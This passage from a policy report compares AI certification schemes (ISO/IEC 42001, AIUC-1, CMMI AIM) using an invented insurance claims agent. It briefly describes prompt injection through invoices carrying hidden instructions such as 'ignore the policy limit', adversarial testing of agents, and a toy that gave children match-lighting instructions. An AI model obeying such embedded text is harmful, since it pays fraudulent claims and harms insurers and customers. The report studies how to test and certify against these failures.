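
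ISO/IEC 42006 also affects how long an audit takes. A firm that only uses AI needs less scrutiny than one that develops and supplies it, and DNV calculates audit time from the firm's role and the complexity of its systems. Savini says lead auditors often discover things that did not come up when the firm signed the contract. An integrator could save money by claiming that it only uses someone else's model, so an auditor who notices on site that it does more is an important safeguard.

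Some of the best-known certificates are older than these rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024, and Cognizant received one that December. According to AI Governance Handbook, Anthropic followed in January 2025. Their auditors may have been competent, but there was no common standard for judging this.

National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. UKAS, the British body, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). The rules of Accredia, the Italian body, allow unannounced assessments and "mystery audits" of the bodies it accredits, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One of its working groups wrote guidance in 2025 on using them more systematically. These checks resemble the surprise visits in Gujarat, although the firm still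 chooses and pays its certifier.

### One control at the claims firm

The control on verification and validation illustrates how much an auditor can check. It requires a firm to define and document how it tests an AI system and to set criteria for using those tests. The claims firm gives the auditor its re-testing procedure, its file of 5,000 past claims, signed test records for the last four updates and a rule that any update with more than 2 per cent wrongful refusals must wait for review.

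The auditor compares the records with the list of model versions the firm has used. She asks the engineer to describe the latest update and checks that somebody reviewed the update that scored 2.3 per cent. If the firm installed a fifth version without a test record, she reports a nonconformity, and the firm must correct it. A firm that expects these checks is less likely to skip a test when an insurer is in a hurry.

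But the auditor does not run any claims through the agent herself. The standard does not set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals either, so a limit of 6 per cent could also pass if the firm had reasons for it. The test file might contain no invoices with hidden instructions. A good auditor would ask why, since the firm was supposed to consider misuse. A less experienced one might be satisfied with a large file and complete records. If the agent obeyed hidden instructions 30 per cent of the time, the audit would not measure that.

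Savini says that the standard does not certify the product or service, but that the audit's main subject is the AI systems within the management system. These statements are compatible because auditors examine how the firm handles each system and rely on the firm's own tests for evidence of how the system behaves.

### Who holds the certificate

Data on the uptake of ISO/IEC 42001 are still poor. The ISO Survey, the main yearly count of management system certificates, left the standard out until its 2025 edition, so there is no trend to examine. One certifier, DNV, had issued 46 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026, six of them in Italy. Even if DNV had issued only 1 per cent of the total, there would be 4,600. By comparison, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO 27001, and Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) lists 1,611,729 for ISO 9001.

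The first few national counts of AI certificates could be misleading. The survey's total for ISO 9001 rose by 636,140, or 76 per cent, between 2023 and 2024, and China alone had 651,851 certificates in 2024. The increase probably reflects a change in which certificates the survey counted rather than a surge in adoption. A similar change could make a country seem to lead in AI certificates.

The holders include model developers, cloud companies, consultancies and their customers. AI Governance Handbook also names UiPath, which sells automation software, and IBM's Granite models. Among large IT services firms, Cognizant, an American company with much of its workforce in India, is the most direct link to the Indian experience. It was one of the firms advertising "enterprise CMM 5" in 2004. DNV called Cognizant's certificate the first in the world, although AWS had announced one a month earlier.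 Member firms of KPMG, the accounting and consulting network, held certificates in India, Australia, Spain and the United States before its international organisation obtained its own (KPMG, 2025).

Readers can learn little from a certificate holder's name without knowing what the certificate covers. The table is based on the announcements by AWS and Iberdrola España (2025), the certificate that ACM Cert (2026) issued to the Italian advisory firm of the consultancy EY, and Auditdata's certificate.

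| Holder | Date | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Four AI services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Iberdrola España, an energy company | December 2025 | GURIA, an AI assistant for employees |
| Auditdata | April 2026 | Its use of AI in developing software, in consulting and in internal work |
| EY Advisory, Italy | April 2026 | Designing, customising, integrating, monitoring and improving AI systems and services |

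The scope of EY's certificate describes an integrator's work, while Iberdrola España's covers one tool that its own staff use. Auditdata's certificate states that it does not authorise the labelling of products. A buyer who saw only "ISO 42001 certified" could easily miss these details. The label "Enterprise CMM 5" had the same problem, but a buyer can at least ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and read its scope.

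Integrators also need to be careful about relying on a supplier's certificate. AWS, whose Bedrock service lets companies build on models from several developers, passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings and says this gives customers further assurance. The audit does give the claims firm some evidence about how AWS runs Bedrock, but the certificate does not cover the agent that the firm builds on Bedrock.

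### Why firms seek it

Marketing seems to matter as much as it did for Indian software exporters. KPMG announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms' international entities to obtain the certificate. AWS said it was the first major cloud provider to do so, and Iberdrola España said it was the first multinational in Spain to certify a global process. Firms probably define such narrow categories because they think being early will impress people. The chief executive of a small Singapore company, Cedars Digital (2026), said that trust would become "the defining factor of competitiveness". Consultancies have another motive, since they can sell advice on a standard more easily if they have met it themselves. KPMG's Swiss firm published a guide to certification in July 2026, and Deloitte advised Cedars Digital on its certification.

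Buyers' demands may become a more important reason to get certified. Savini describes the standard as voluntary but contractual, meaning that a customer's contract may require it. Public tenders could require it too. In 2025 Accredia issued guidelines on how public bodies should ask for accredited certificates in tenders, with a section on AI. The guidelines aim to make such requests precise and reduce disputes, but they are not evidence that many tenders include them. If tenders start to require the certificate, firms that bid will need one even if they have no interest in advertising it.

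European regulation may also motivate firms to seek certification. Futurum's *Exprivia's ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), an analyst's note on an Italian IT company, suggests that EU AI Act milestones from late 2026 onwards could sharply increase demand for certified suppliers. The certificate has less legal value than this forecast might imply.

### What it counts for under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its most detailed requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. The provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system itself meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. AgentCertified points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace this assessment, because the standard contains no technical requirements for individual systems.

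If the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), but that alone does not create the presumption. European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, for the Act.

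The certificate can still reduce the work of complying. AgentCertified finds that the standard matches the Act best on risk management, quality management and monitoring after a system goes on sale. A certified provider will already have people, records and procedures for these tasks. It would need to check that they address the risks the Act covers, and then show that its system passes.

Many integrators will not have a high-risk system. The claims firm's agent handles home, car and travel claims, so it probably falls outside the high-risk category for life and health insurance. The Act gives such a firm little reason to seek the certificate, even though a badly tested agent could do customers real harm.

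### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

AIUC-1 comes from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that announced $15 million in funding in July 2025. It has about 50 requirements, and AIUC modelled it on SOC 2 and Moody's credit ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The requirements cover data privacy, security, safety, reliability and harm to society, and are more specific to AI agents than most of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* lists requirements to detect hostile inputs and to restrict unsafe tool calls, which are actions an agent takes through other software, such as sending a payment.

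The Cloud Security Alliance describes how a firm gets certified. Once the firm's weaknesses are identified, AIUC helps fix them, which may involve rewriting policies or changing the agent. AIUC then attacks the agent in simulated scenarios, looking for invented answers, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the firm conforms. BSI, one of the auditors, assesses the firm's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

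The claims firm could not pass this kind of test on well-kept records alone. If its agent approves a payment because an invoice contains the words "ignore the policy limit", the tester sees it. The scheme also calls for outside testing every quarter, so a problem in a new version of the model should be found sooner than under a yearly audit. It could still go unnoticed for up to three months unless the firm tests each version itself.

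| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI, within a stated scope | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Evidence | Documents, records and interviews | The same, plus simulated attacks |
| Repeat checks | Surveillance every year, renewal after three years | Adversarial tests every quarter |
| Owner of the requirements | International standards bodies | AIUC |
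| Link to insurance | None built in | A certificate can support a policy for the agent |

AIUC can also change its requirements much faster than an international standards body can. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC reviews them every quarter, and that a revision in January 2026 added controls for voice agents. The following month ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. But a company that writes its own standard may also be tempted to adjust it to suit an important customer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a change was made for that reason or to address a new kind of product.

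### What a passed test can show

Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks. A management system audit involves no such testing, but even this many tests cannot show that an agent is safe in every use. An agent that passes 5,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.06 per cent on tests of that kind, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, if the agent met 100,000 such attacks in a year, it could fail about 60 times.

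The larger uncertainty is whether the tests resemble what the agent will face. Fraudsters may eventually find methods that no tester tried. The agent might also resist every attack and still misread the exclusion clauses in one insurer's policies, an error that only someone who knows those policies would notice. ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage here because it requires the firm to assess how its own system could harm people in its own setting. An integrator could use that assessment to tell testers what to look for.

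What the firm discloses also affects how much the tests help buyers. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether an agent resisted every attack or failed against some of the less serious ones. A bank choosing between two agents would learn far more from the failure rate for each kind of attack than from the total number of attacks.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Insurance is the most original part of AIUC's business. The ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from false answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest, and established insurers back it. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurers had improved safety before by setting up laboratories to test electrical appliances and creating crash-test standards for cars. He said that independent bodies, not Toyota, do the crash testing.

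Insurance could correct a weakness in ordinary certification. An auditor who passes a careless firm usually loses nothing when the firm's product fails, but an insurer has to pay. The insurer has a reason to want strict tests, charge more for risky agents and refuse the worst ones.

AIUC's independence is less clear than the comparison with crash tests suggests. It writes the standard, helps firms meet it, runs the attacks and arranges the insurance. The rules for ISO certifiers forbid them to certify a management system they have advised on, so Cedars Digital used Deloitte for advice and SGS for the certificate. AIUC-1 has an outside auditor, but the auditor receives test results from AIUC, which has already helped to improve the agent. If other insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC also has less to lose from a lenient test than an insurer that tests the agents it covers. The insurers bearing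 those losses would then need to check AIUC's work.

Insurers care more about harms that are likely to lead to claims. If the claims agent pays a fraudulent invoice, someone loses money and may claim on the policy, but if it wrongly refuses a customer who gives up without complaining, the insurer pays nothing. Harms that are small, widely spread or hard to prove can cost the insurer very little even when they are serious for the people affected.

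### Whether certified systems are safer

The closest available comparison is with information security certificates. The Italian trade publication LineaEDP reports that companies with accredited certificates are more secure and less exposed to attacks than companies without them. This is encouraging, but it could be a selection effect, since companies that are already more secure may be more likely to seek certification.

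AI certificates are too recent for a long before-and-after study like the one by Harter and colleagues. AWS has held its certificate for about two years, and AIUC-1 is newer than that. But researchers could run the same hidden attacks and ordinary tasks on agents from certified and uncertified integrators, then repeat the tests as some of the uncertified firms prepare for certification. Comparing firms that use the same model would help separate the effects of the integrators' work from those of the developer's.

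Insurers could contribute data on actual losses. If they insured only certified agents, they could not compare those with uncertified ones, but they could still check whether agents with better test results led to fewer claims. They would have a commercial reason to check, because a test that does not predict losses is of little use for setting premiums.

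## CMMI AIM, the 2026 maturity model for AI

In June 2026 the CMMI Institute launched CMMI AIM (Artificial Intelligence Maturity), which extends the CMM's successor, CMMI, to AI. The institute belongs to ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and manage information technology. AIM grades firms by maturity level, as the CMM did, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is pass-or-fail. ISACA says AIM applies to organisations that build AI and to those "acquiring, integrating or using" it.

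### What AIM adds to CMMI

AIM adds guidance on AI to the existing CMMI model, which divides an organisation's work into 31 practice areas, such as planning, peer review and risk management. According to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), all 31 areas now contain material on AI, as do nearly half of the individual practices. A working group of more than 25 specialists wrote this material, with input from about 100 companies.

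The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) classes the additions as "context specific" information, which explains how a practice applies in a particular field and gives examples of activities and records. The additions do not create new requirements. At the invented claims firm, an appraiser would ask whether the firm checks its product properly, and could use the AI material to decide what "properly" means for an agent that reads invoices. This lets one maturity model fit very different firms, but two appraisers might expect different tests from the same firm.

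An index in the guidance lists 136 practices with AI additions, only ten of which are at Level 4 or 5. A buyer therefore can't assume that a Level 5 firm has met many more AI-specific expectations than a Level 3 firm.

Under AIM, firms also identify how much they leave to the AI. At the first stage, people use AI to help them decide. In the middle, the AI does the work under human oversight, and at the last stage it works independently. The claims firm's agent would be at the first stage if it only summarised claims for an adjuster, who could notice a misread exclusion clause. If it paid or refused small claims by itself, the same mistake would reach the customer before anyone had looked at it.

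### How a firm gets a level

AIM appraisals use CMMI's established methods. The CMMI Institute's *Appraisals* explains that a firm gets its rating through a benchmark appraisal, in which a certified lead appraiser heads a team of at least four people. The rating lasts three years. The firm can then extend it by two years at a time through a sustainment appraisal, a smaller check that needs a team of only two. It can do this up to three times in a row, so about nine years could pass between benchmark appraisals.

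Even a three-year rating would span about nine versions of an AI product if the claims firm's supplier releases a new one every four months.

Lead appraisers take extra training before leading an AIM appraisal. CMMI Institute's product page, *CMMI AIM*, lists a one-day course on planning and conducting these appraisals and another on managing AI projects. An experienced appraiser may be able to learn the new material in two days, but probably not how to judge whether a firm's tests for hidden instructions are any good. The appraiser would need a teammate who knows how AI systems fail.

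AIM appraisals should draw on larger samples than many ordinary CMMI appraisals because they always cover at least three of CMMI's domains, or fields of work. Since January 2024, the CMMI Institute has required extra sampling when an appraisal covers more than one domain, according to its *Domain Sampling Factor*. As with other CMMI ratings, firms decide whether to publish the result.

Firms may use only two of the five levels. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) shows that 75 per cent of CMMI appraisals in 2025 were at Level 3 and 24 per cent at Level 5. If AIM follows this pattern, careless integrators, who have the most to gain from basic improvements, will not have a modest first level that buyers recognise.

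### The optional Safety domain

CMMI has eight domains, and a firm seeking an AIM rating must include three of them. ISACA says the firm can add others that it considers relevant to its business objectives.

| Domain | What it covers in AIM | Status in an appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Managing data and its quality | Required |
| Security | Using AI platforms and tools securely | Required |
| Development | Designing, building and using AI products | Required, unless the firm chooses Services |
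| Services | Delivering services that include AI | Required, unless the firm chooses Development |
| Safety | Making AI-related harm less likely and less severe | Optional |
| Suppliers | Working with AI suppliers and partners | Optional |
| People | Preparing staff to work with AI | Optional |
| Virtual | Working together remotely | Optional |

The Safety domain covers harm to society as well as harm from the product, so it is the closest of the eight to an integrator's safety practice. The Suppliers domain is also important to integrators. It covers ready-made components, which the 1993 CMM largely ignored, but an integrator can leave this domain out of the appraisal.

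An appraisal without the Safety domain may still address some of the same risks. The AI material also covers risk management, testing and incident handling, and the Security domain should lead the claims firm to consider fraudsters who hide instructions in invoices. The firm could more easily overlook harms that cost it nothing, such as wrongly refused claims that customers do not challenge.

Choosing Safety would not fully solve this problem. Only four practices in CMMI's safety area have AI additions, none of them above Level 3. The CMMI Institute's suggested measures of safety come mostly from the workplace: working time lost to injuries, incidents that cause injury, damage or disruption, and breaches of safety rules. A wrongful refusal does not fit any of these well, so the claims firm would have to devise its own measure.

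Few firms have chosen the Safety domain in ordinary CMMI appraisals so far. It makes up 0.1 per cent of the domains appraised, compared with 88.3 per cent for Development, according to the CMMI Institute. Security and Data account for 0.5 and 0.3 per cent, so making those two compulsory is a real change. AI firms have more reason to choose Safety than firms that write payroll software. But adding it takes more work without raising the headline number of the rating, so firms that mainly want something to show customers may leave it out.

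A buyer who sees only "AIM Level 5" cannot tell whether the appraisers considered the Safety domain. A CMMI Institute case study reports an early Level 5 AIM appraisal, in 2026, of Infosys, which had reached Level 5 of the original CMM in 1999. The case study states that the appraisal covered Development, Security and Data, the minimum set of domains.

Buyers also need to check that a rating is for AIM. In May 2026, before the launch, the software company Ascendion (2026) announced a CMMI Level 5 rating for Development and Services. It said the rating validated the engineering system behind more than 10,000 AI agents in use at large companies. The appraisal did not use the AIM view or include Data, Security or Safety, though it may well have found disciplined engineering.

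### The pilots at IBM, Infosys and GTSC

IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC) piloted AIM before its launch. According to ISACA, the pilots were meant to confirm that appraisers could apply the model reliably and consistently across industries.

The people testing the model had also helped create it. IBM Consulting sponsored the working group that wrote the AI material. Infosys (2026) says it helped shape the framework and completed the assessment. KPMG helped validate the approach, and one of its partners, Sankaran Venkataramani, was in the working group and the pilot. It makes sense to develop a model with firms that understand it, but willing, well-informed firms are also the easiest to appraise. Nobody appears to have published the obvious test of consistency, in which two separate teams rate the same firm.

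Mitchell (2026) reports in *Infosys completes CMMI AI maturity pilot assessment* that the Infosys pilot covered software development, maintenance, testing and support in which staff use AI. The pilot is useful to clients who worry about errors in code written with AI, but a bank cannot learn from it whether an AI agent that Infosys builds for its customers is safe.

GTSC has given the fullest account of what changed. In an interview that ISACA published about six months after the pilot, the firm said AI had been "everywhere at GTSC and nowhere at the organizational level". Teams had used it well but separately, and nobody had clearly been in charge. After the pilot, the chief executive appointed a chief AI officer, and the firm issued its first company-wide AI security policy and added AI to its internal quality audits. The table pairs these changes with evidence that would suggest they had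 reduced harm, but GTSC reports none of that evidence.

| Change in governance | Evidence that it reduced harm |
|---|---|
| A chief AI officer with defined authority | Dangerous uses of AI that the officer stopped |
| A policy limiting staff to approved, company-managed AI accounts | Fewer leaks of client data through other tools |
| AI in internal quality audits | Fewer serious errors in work done with AI |

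The results GTSC reports are about speed. One team used AI to modernise a system in about a month, compared with an estimate of three to four months without AI. Staff now prepare parts of bids in hours instead of weeks. These gains probably come from the AI tools rather than the pilot, since some GTSC teams were already using AI productively before it began. The firm is also setting up measures such as how many staff complete training and how consistently it approves new tools. These would track whether staff follow the new rules, but not whether the rules prevent harm.

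The account comes from the firm itself and appeared on the website of the maturity model's owner, so it is likely to be favourable, but it is fairly candid. GTSC says that it is still rolling out the policy and that "a policy nobody can act on is theater". It also warns of the "AI handoff", when everyone assumes that someone else has checked the AI's work. An integrator could easily make this mistake with an AI model that its supplier has already tested.

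GTSC advises other firms to go in "looking for gaps, not a good score". GTSC could do this more easily because the pilot seems to have been an unrated evaluation. The firm plans to seek an AIM rating in 2027, along with an ordinary Level 5 rating, and will then have a reason to want a good score. Firms that want to improve could use the unrated evaluation alone, but it would give them nothing to show buyers.

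### A security model without a certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) mainly as a planning tool. The model applies the CMM's five levels to the security programme of a firm that uses AI. It has 12 categories, including governance, application security and incident response. Each category has one to three objectives per level, starting at Level 2, and a companion document lists the evidence an assessor would look for.

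Some objectives apply only to certain ways of using a model, such as running it on the firm's own machines, going through a cloud company's managed service or calling the developer's service directly. The claims firm could ignore the objectives for self-hosted models and focus on others, such as controlling which version of a model it uses and restricting what the agent can do through other software.

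The Alliance calls its model "a set of guidelines, not a mandate" and advises most firms against aiming for Level 5 in most categories, because the extra cost often exceeds the reduction in risk. It suggests Levels 3 to 4 for many large firms, and Levels 2 to 3 for smaller firms or those new to AI. A firm can be at different levels in different categories. The advice is sensible, but firms would find it hard to follow if buyers demanded a single number, as Farmers Insurance did.

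A firm that assesses itself privately has little reason to exaggerate, but it can still overlook its own weaknesses. A careless firm has no commercial reason to use the model at all. The Alliance says the model does not establish whether a particular AI project is secure. The Alliance publishes a separate set of controls and a questionnaire for that purpose. Security also does not cover harms such as wrongful refusals.

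### The institute's case for AIM

ISACA argues that many organisations have principles for AI but few apply them in their daily work. GTSC is a good example. Firms that already use CMMI can add AI to processes their staff know. AIM also comes with a detailed mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, so a firm certified to that standard should not have to repeat the work.

The model also tries to prevent box-ticking. The CMMI Institute warns that firms which aim only for compliance often add cost without improving performance. Two of CMMI's practice areas cover whether senior managers support the processes and whether staff habitually follow them. Appraisers who find that a firm's re-testing procedure exists only in its handbook therefore have grounds to mark the firm down.

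The CMMI Institute's main evidence is the record of ordinary CMMI. From 2020 to 2025, organisations in 24,246 appraisals reported 83,379 objectives for improvement, and the institute says they achieved 92 per cent of them. That figure includes 4 per cent that were "soon to be achieved". Among firms with the relevant objectives, defects relative to product size fell by an average of 22 per cent.

Appraisal teams checked these results, so they are better evidence than unsupported claims. But the organisations chose their own objectives and could have chosen easy ones. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell how much they would have improved anyway. Only 50 of the 83,379 objectives concerned safety, although the yearly number rose from 12 in 2024 to 23 in 2025.

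The institute sells AIM mainly as a way to innovate faster and earn more from AI, and also as a way to lower risk. This may help the model spread, since more firms will pay for higher returns than for fewer wrongful refusals. It also makes firms likely to set productivity goals and leave out safety, in which case a high maturity level would be little evidence of whether a firm's AI causes harm.

The consultancy Accenture and Carnegie Mellon University, where the CMM began, released a competitor to AIM in the same month (Jamison, 2026, *Accenture, Carnegie Mellon Launch AI Adoption Maturity Model*). If buyers accept any of several maturity models, an integrator can choose the one with the weakest safety requirements.

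The institute could close the largest gap in AIM without writing a new model, by making the Safety domain compulsory for uses where AI works independently. Firms already have to identify those uses. The claims firm could then leave out the Safety domain while its agent only summarised claims, but would have to include it before advertising an AIM level for an agent that refuses claims.

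## How AI integrators differ from Indian software contractors

Developers who build on other companies' AI models generally worry about safety, but what they do about it varies widely. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these developers and surveyed 86 practitioners online. They also sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, by what had gone wrong.

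The researchers contacted 667 people on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models that others can download and retrain. They interviewed 13 of them, who may care more about safety than those who did not reply. The other five interviewees were personal contacts. The invented claims firm has less control over its model than someone who downloads one, because it uses the model through the supplier's own service.

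### What developers do now

Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing their systems for safety. One picked some questions at random and read the answers. Another scored answers automatically and sent the worst ones to people for review. Fewer described doing any safety work before they started building. Five had looked into what was known about a model's risks, and three had worked out who would use the system and which subjects would be sensitive for those users. Eight trusted that their model suppliers had followed good safety practice. GTSC, one of the firms that piloted AIM, warned against this assumption.

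In the survey, developers rated how much effort they put into each practice, from 1 (none) to 4 (a critical priority). Testing averaged 3.07, documentation 2.93 and collecting users' feedback on safety 2.86. About one in eight developers never collected such feedback. Interviewees described very different rules for similar risks. One company required its staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team had only a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

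The table shows how important developers considered some of the main concerns and how often each appeared in the incident reports. One incident can involve several concerns.

| Concern | Average importance, from 1 to 5 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the data used to retrain a model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
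| Unintended use or over-reliance | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to how people misuse their products. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because they are all high and close together. People who report incidents also rarely see a system's training data, so the database probably undercounts training data problems. The interviews are better evidence, since only six of the 18 developers raised unintended use.

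Gao and colleagues recommend a certificate comparable to ISO/IEC 42001 but lighter, graded and automated. Of the developers they surveyed, 79 per cent agreed that unclear safety policies were a difficulty, and a certificate's requirements could give them a checklist. But 83 per cent said they lacked people to do the work, which a checklist would not fix. One interviewee saw disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures, and a firm could use a certificate the same way.

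### More certificates than published safety tests

Many companies that sell AI agents already hold certificates, but few publish evidence that their agents are safe. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what was public about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. All but five had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. But when they looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, they found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56 per cent). For 25 agents they found no results from the company's own safety tests, and they found outside testing documented for only three.

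Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself, not just the underlying model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own models, made all four agents. HubSpot, which sells business software and builds its agents on OpenAI's models, is closer to a typical integrator. It lists SOC 2 among its certifications and had an outside firm test its security, but it did not publish the test's method or results.

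Companies may run tests they do not publish, and they commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Staufer and colleagues also left out specialised products such as claims agents. Still, the pattern suggests that companies publish what their customers ask for. Business customers have asked for SOC 2 reports for years, but few seem to ask how often an agent obeys a hidden instruction.

In a study that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) announced in November 2026, only 10 per cent of firms using AI said they let it act without human oversight. TCS sells AI services, and "oversight" could mean anything from reading every decision to checking a dashboard once a week.

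### Who bears the harm

When an Indian exporter delivered bad code in the 1990s, its client usually suffered most of the harm. The client had to repair the software or do without it, and could give its next project to someone else. An integrator's mistakes more often harm people who did not choose the integrator. Diligenta, a British life and pensions business owned by TCS, plans to use Anthropic's model, Claude, to improve service for more than 22 million policyholders, according to Anthropic (2026). Those policyholders did not choose the model or the company that builds on it.

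Certification spread in India because buyers rewarded it. A buyer of AI may have little reason to reward safety, and may even profit from some failures. Suppose an insurer hires a firm whose AI agent handles 100,000 valid claims a year, worth $500 each on average, and the agent refuses 1 per cent of them. Those 1,000 refusals save the insurer $500,000. If 200 of the customers complain and get their money, the insurer still keeps $400,000. It would probably care more about the agent's speed than about a certificate based on wrongful refusals.

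Fear of liability could give buyers a stronger motive. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, a teddy bear that the Singapore toymaker FoloToy had built on an OpenAI model. According to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), the bear explained how to find and light matches, and talked in depth about sexual matters when researchers prompted it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned developers, retailers and brands that "we didn't expect it to say that" was unlikely to work as a defence. A toy shop that heeded this warning would want evidence from the toymaker before stocking the bear. Most clients of Indian exporters had less reason to worry about lawsuits from strangers, since they kept their critical projects in-house.

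Liability could therefore make buyers keener on certificates than the customers of Indian software contractors were, but they might want the certificate mainly to show a court. Meyer and Rowan observed that accepted procedures can protect a firm against charges of negligence whether or not they work. A toy shop with that motive would accept any respectable certificate unless courts asked what the examiner had tested. Lawsuits also depend on victims knowing that someone has wronged them. A parent who hears a teddy bear talk about matches knows something is wrong, but a policyholder may never learn that the AI agent misread an exclusion clause.

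### Whether the buyer can find the fault first

Indian exporters' clients could catch many errors with their own acceptance tests. These tests are less useful for AI agents, which handle widely varied inputs and may fail on only a few. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, an insurer that tests the agent on 500 claims has a 61 per cent chance of missing it. Over 100,000 claims, the fault would affect about 100 customers.

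Ordinary software can hide rare faults too, but a programmer can read the code to look for them. McDermid and colleagues point out that safety engineers traditionally depend on seeing how a product works inside. Neither an integrator nor its customer can inspect a supplier's model this way. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 87 per cent of developers agreed that the difficulty of understanding models was a challenge. Staufer and colleagues note a further gap when a business sets up its own agent on a platform like HubSpot's, because the platform's provider cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

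A worthless certificate could therefore do more damage than it did in India, where the client's tests offered some protection. But buyers who cannot judge an AI agent themselves also have more reason to pay for a competent outside examiner. For a small insurer buying an agent to handle claims, an outside examination might be the only serious test before customers start using the agent.

Examiners could also give different firms' AI agents a common test, which CMM appraisers could not do with Indian exporters' software. They could send 10,000 invented claims to an agent overnight, then use the same claims to compare it with other firms' agents. Each Indian exporter wrote different software for each client, so no common test would have worked. Examiners would have this advantage only if the certificate included such tests, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not include them.

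### Whether anyone can write down good behaviour

Indian exporters often worked from requirements and designs that their clients had prepared. If a payroll program paid someone the wrong amount, both the client and the contractor could see the error. AI integrators have fewer clear standards. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," one developer told Gao and colleagues, and 85 per cent of survey respondents agreed that the lack of benchmarks and measures was a problem. In the long study of one division's defects, higher maturity reduced the severity of development defects much less when requirements were ambiguous, so certification may achieve less for AI than it did for payroll software.

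People also use products in ways their makers never planned. One interviewee described software that people used for medical purposes it wasn't certified for. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in the car industry, where engineers sometimes try to assess a part before they know which car it will go into. One of the researchers advised on an electric motor that could drive the rear axle or a single wheel, alone or with other motors. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one real car. A general-purpose agent has far more possible uses than a motor, so an insurer would learn little from a certificate for it about how well the agent handles claims.

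Some good behaviour is easy to specify, however, and model developers have already specified some of it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must review certain high-risk recommendations, including decisions on insurance claims, and have the authority to change them. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. Where law permits, an agent may pay a claim in full without human review, because that decision only benefits the customer. If the claims firm used Claude, its agent could pay a $300 claim in full by itself, but a qualified person would have to review a refusal.

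An auditor can check a rule like this without knowing the right answer to every claim. She can compare the list of refusals with the reviewers' records and look for signs that the reviewers approve every refusal. If one refusal in 100 is wrong, careful reviewers should overturn about 20 of every 2,000, so if they overturned none, she should ask how long they spent on each one.

Anthropic has similar rules for machines that could injure people. For example, limits on a robot's speed and force must come from the equipment or a separate controller, so the model cannot override them. Such rules limit the damage from a model's bad decisions, though they do not guarantee good ones. Certifiers could start with them while researchers work on better measures of safety.

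### Slow appraisals and fast model releases

An integrator's product can change whenever its supplier releases a new model, whereas an Indian exporter's program worked the same way unless someone changed it. OpenAI (2026) presents training for its partner firms as a way to keep up with its "rapid product delivery cycles". The CMM's designers expected each step above Level 2 to take about two years. If a supplier released a new version every four months, an integrator would go through six versions while climbing one level.

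Customers also change what they ask of a system. A developer with experience of customer support told Gao and colleagues that users' questions and problems shift over time. The claims firm's file of 5,000 past claims would slowly become less useful even if its supplier never changed the model, because fraudsters find new methods and insurers rewrite their policies. In the survey, 83 per cent of developers agreed that monitoring and maintaining models was a challenge.

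These are good reasons to distrust an old certificate for a particular AI product, but weaker reasons to distrust one for a process, because a firm can use the same re-testing procedure on every version. Suppose the claims firm needs six weeks to collect test claims and agree on the right answers, and two days to run the test. If it keeps the claims, answers and written procedure, testing three updates a year would take six days, plus some time to add new claims. Without them, it would need another six weeks for each update and would probably skip the test. Indian firms valued written processes partly because their programmers kept leaving. Integrators have the same reason to value them, and a second one because their models keep changing.

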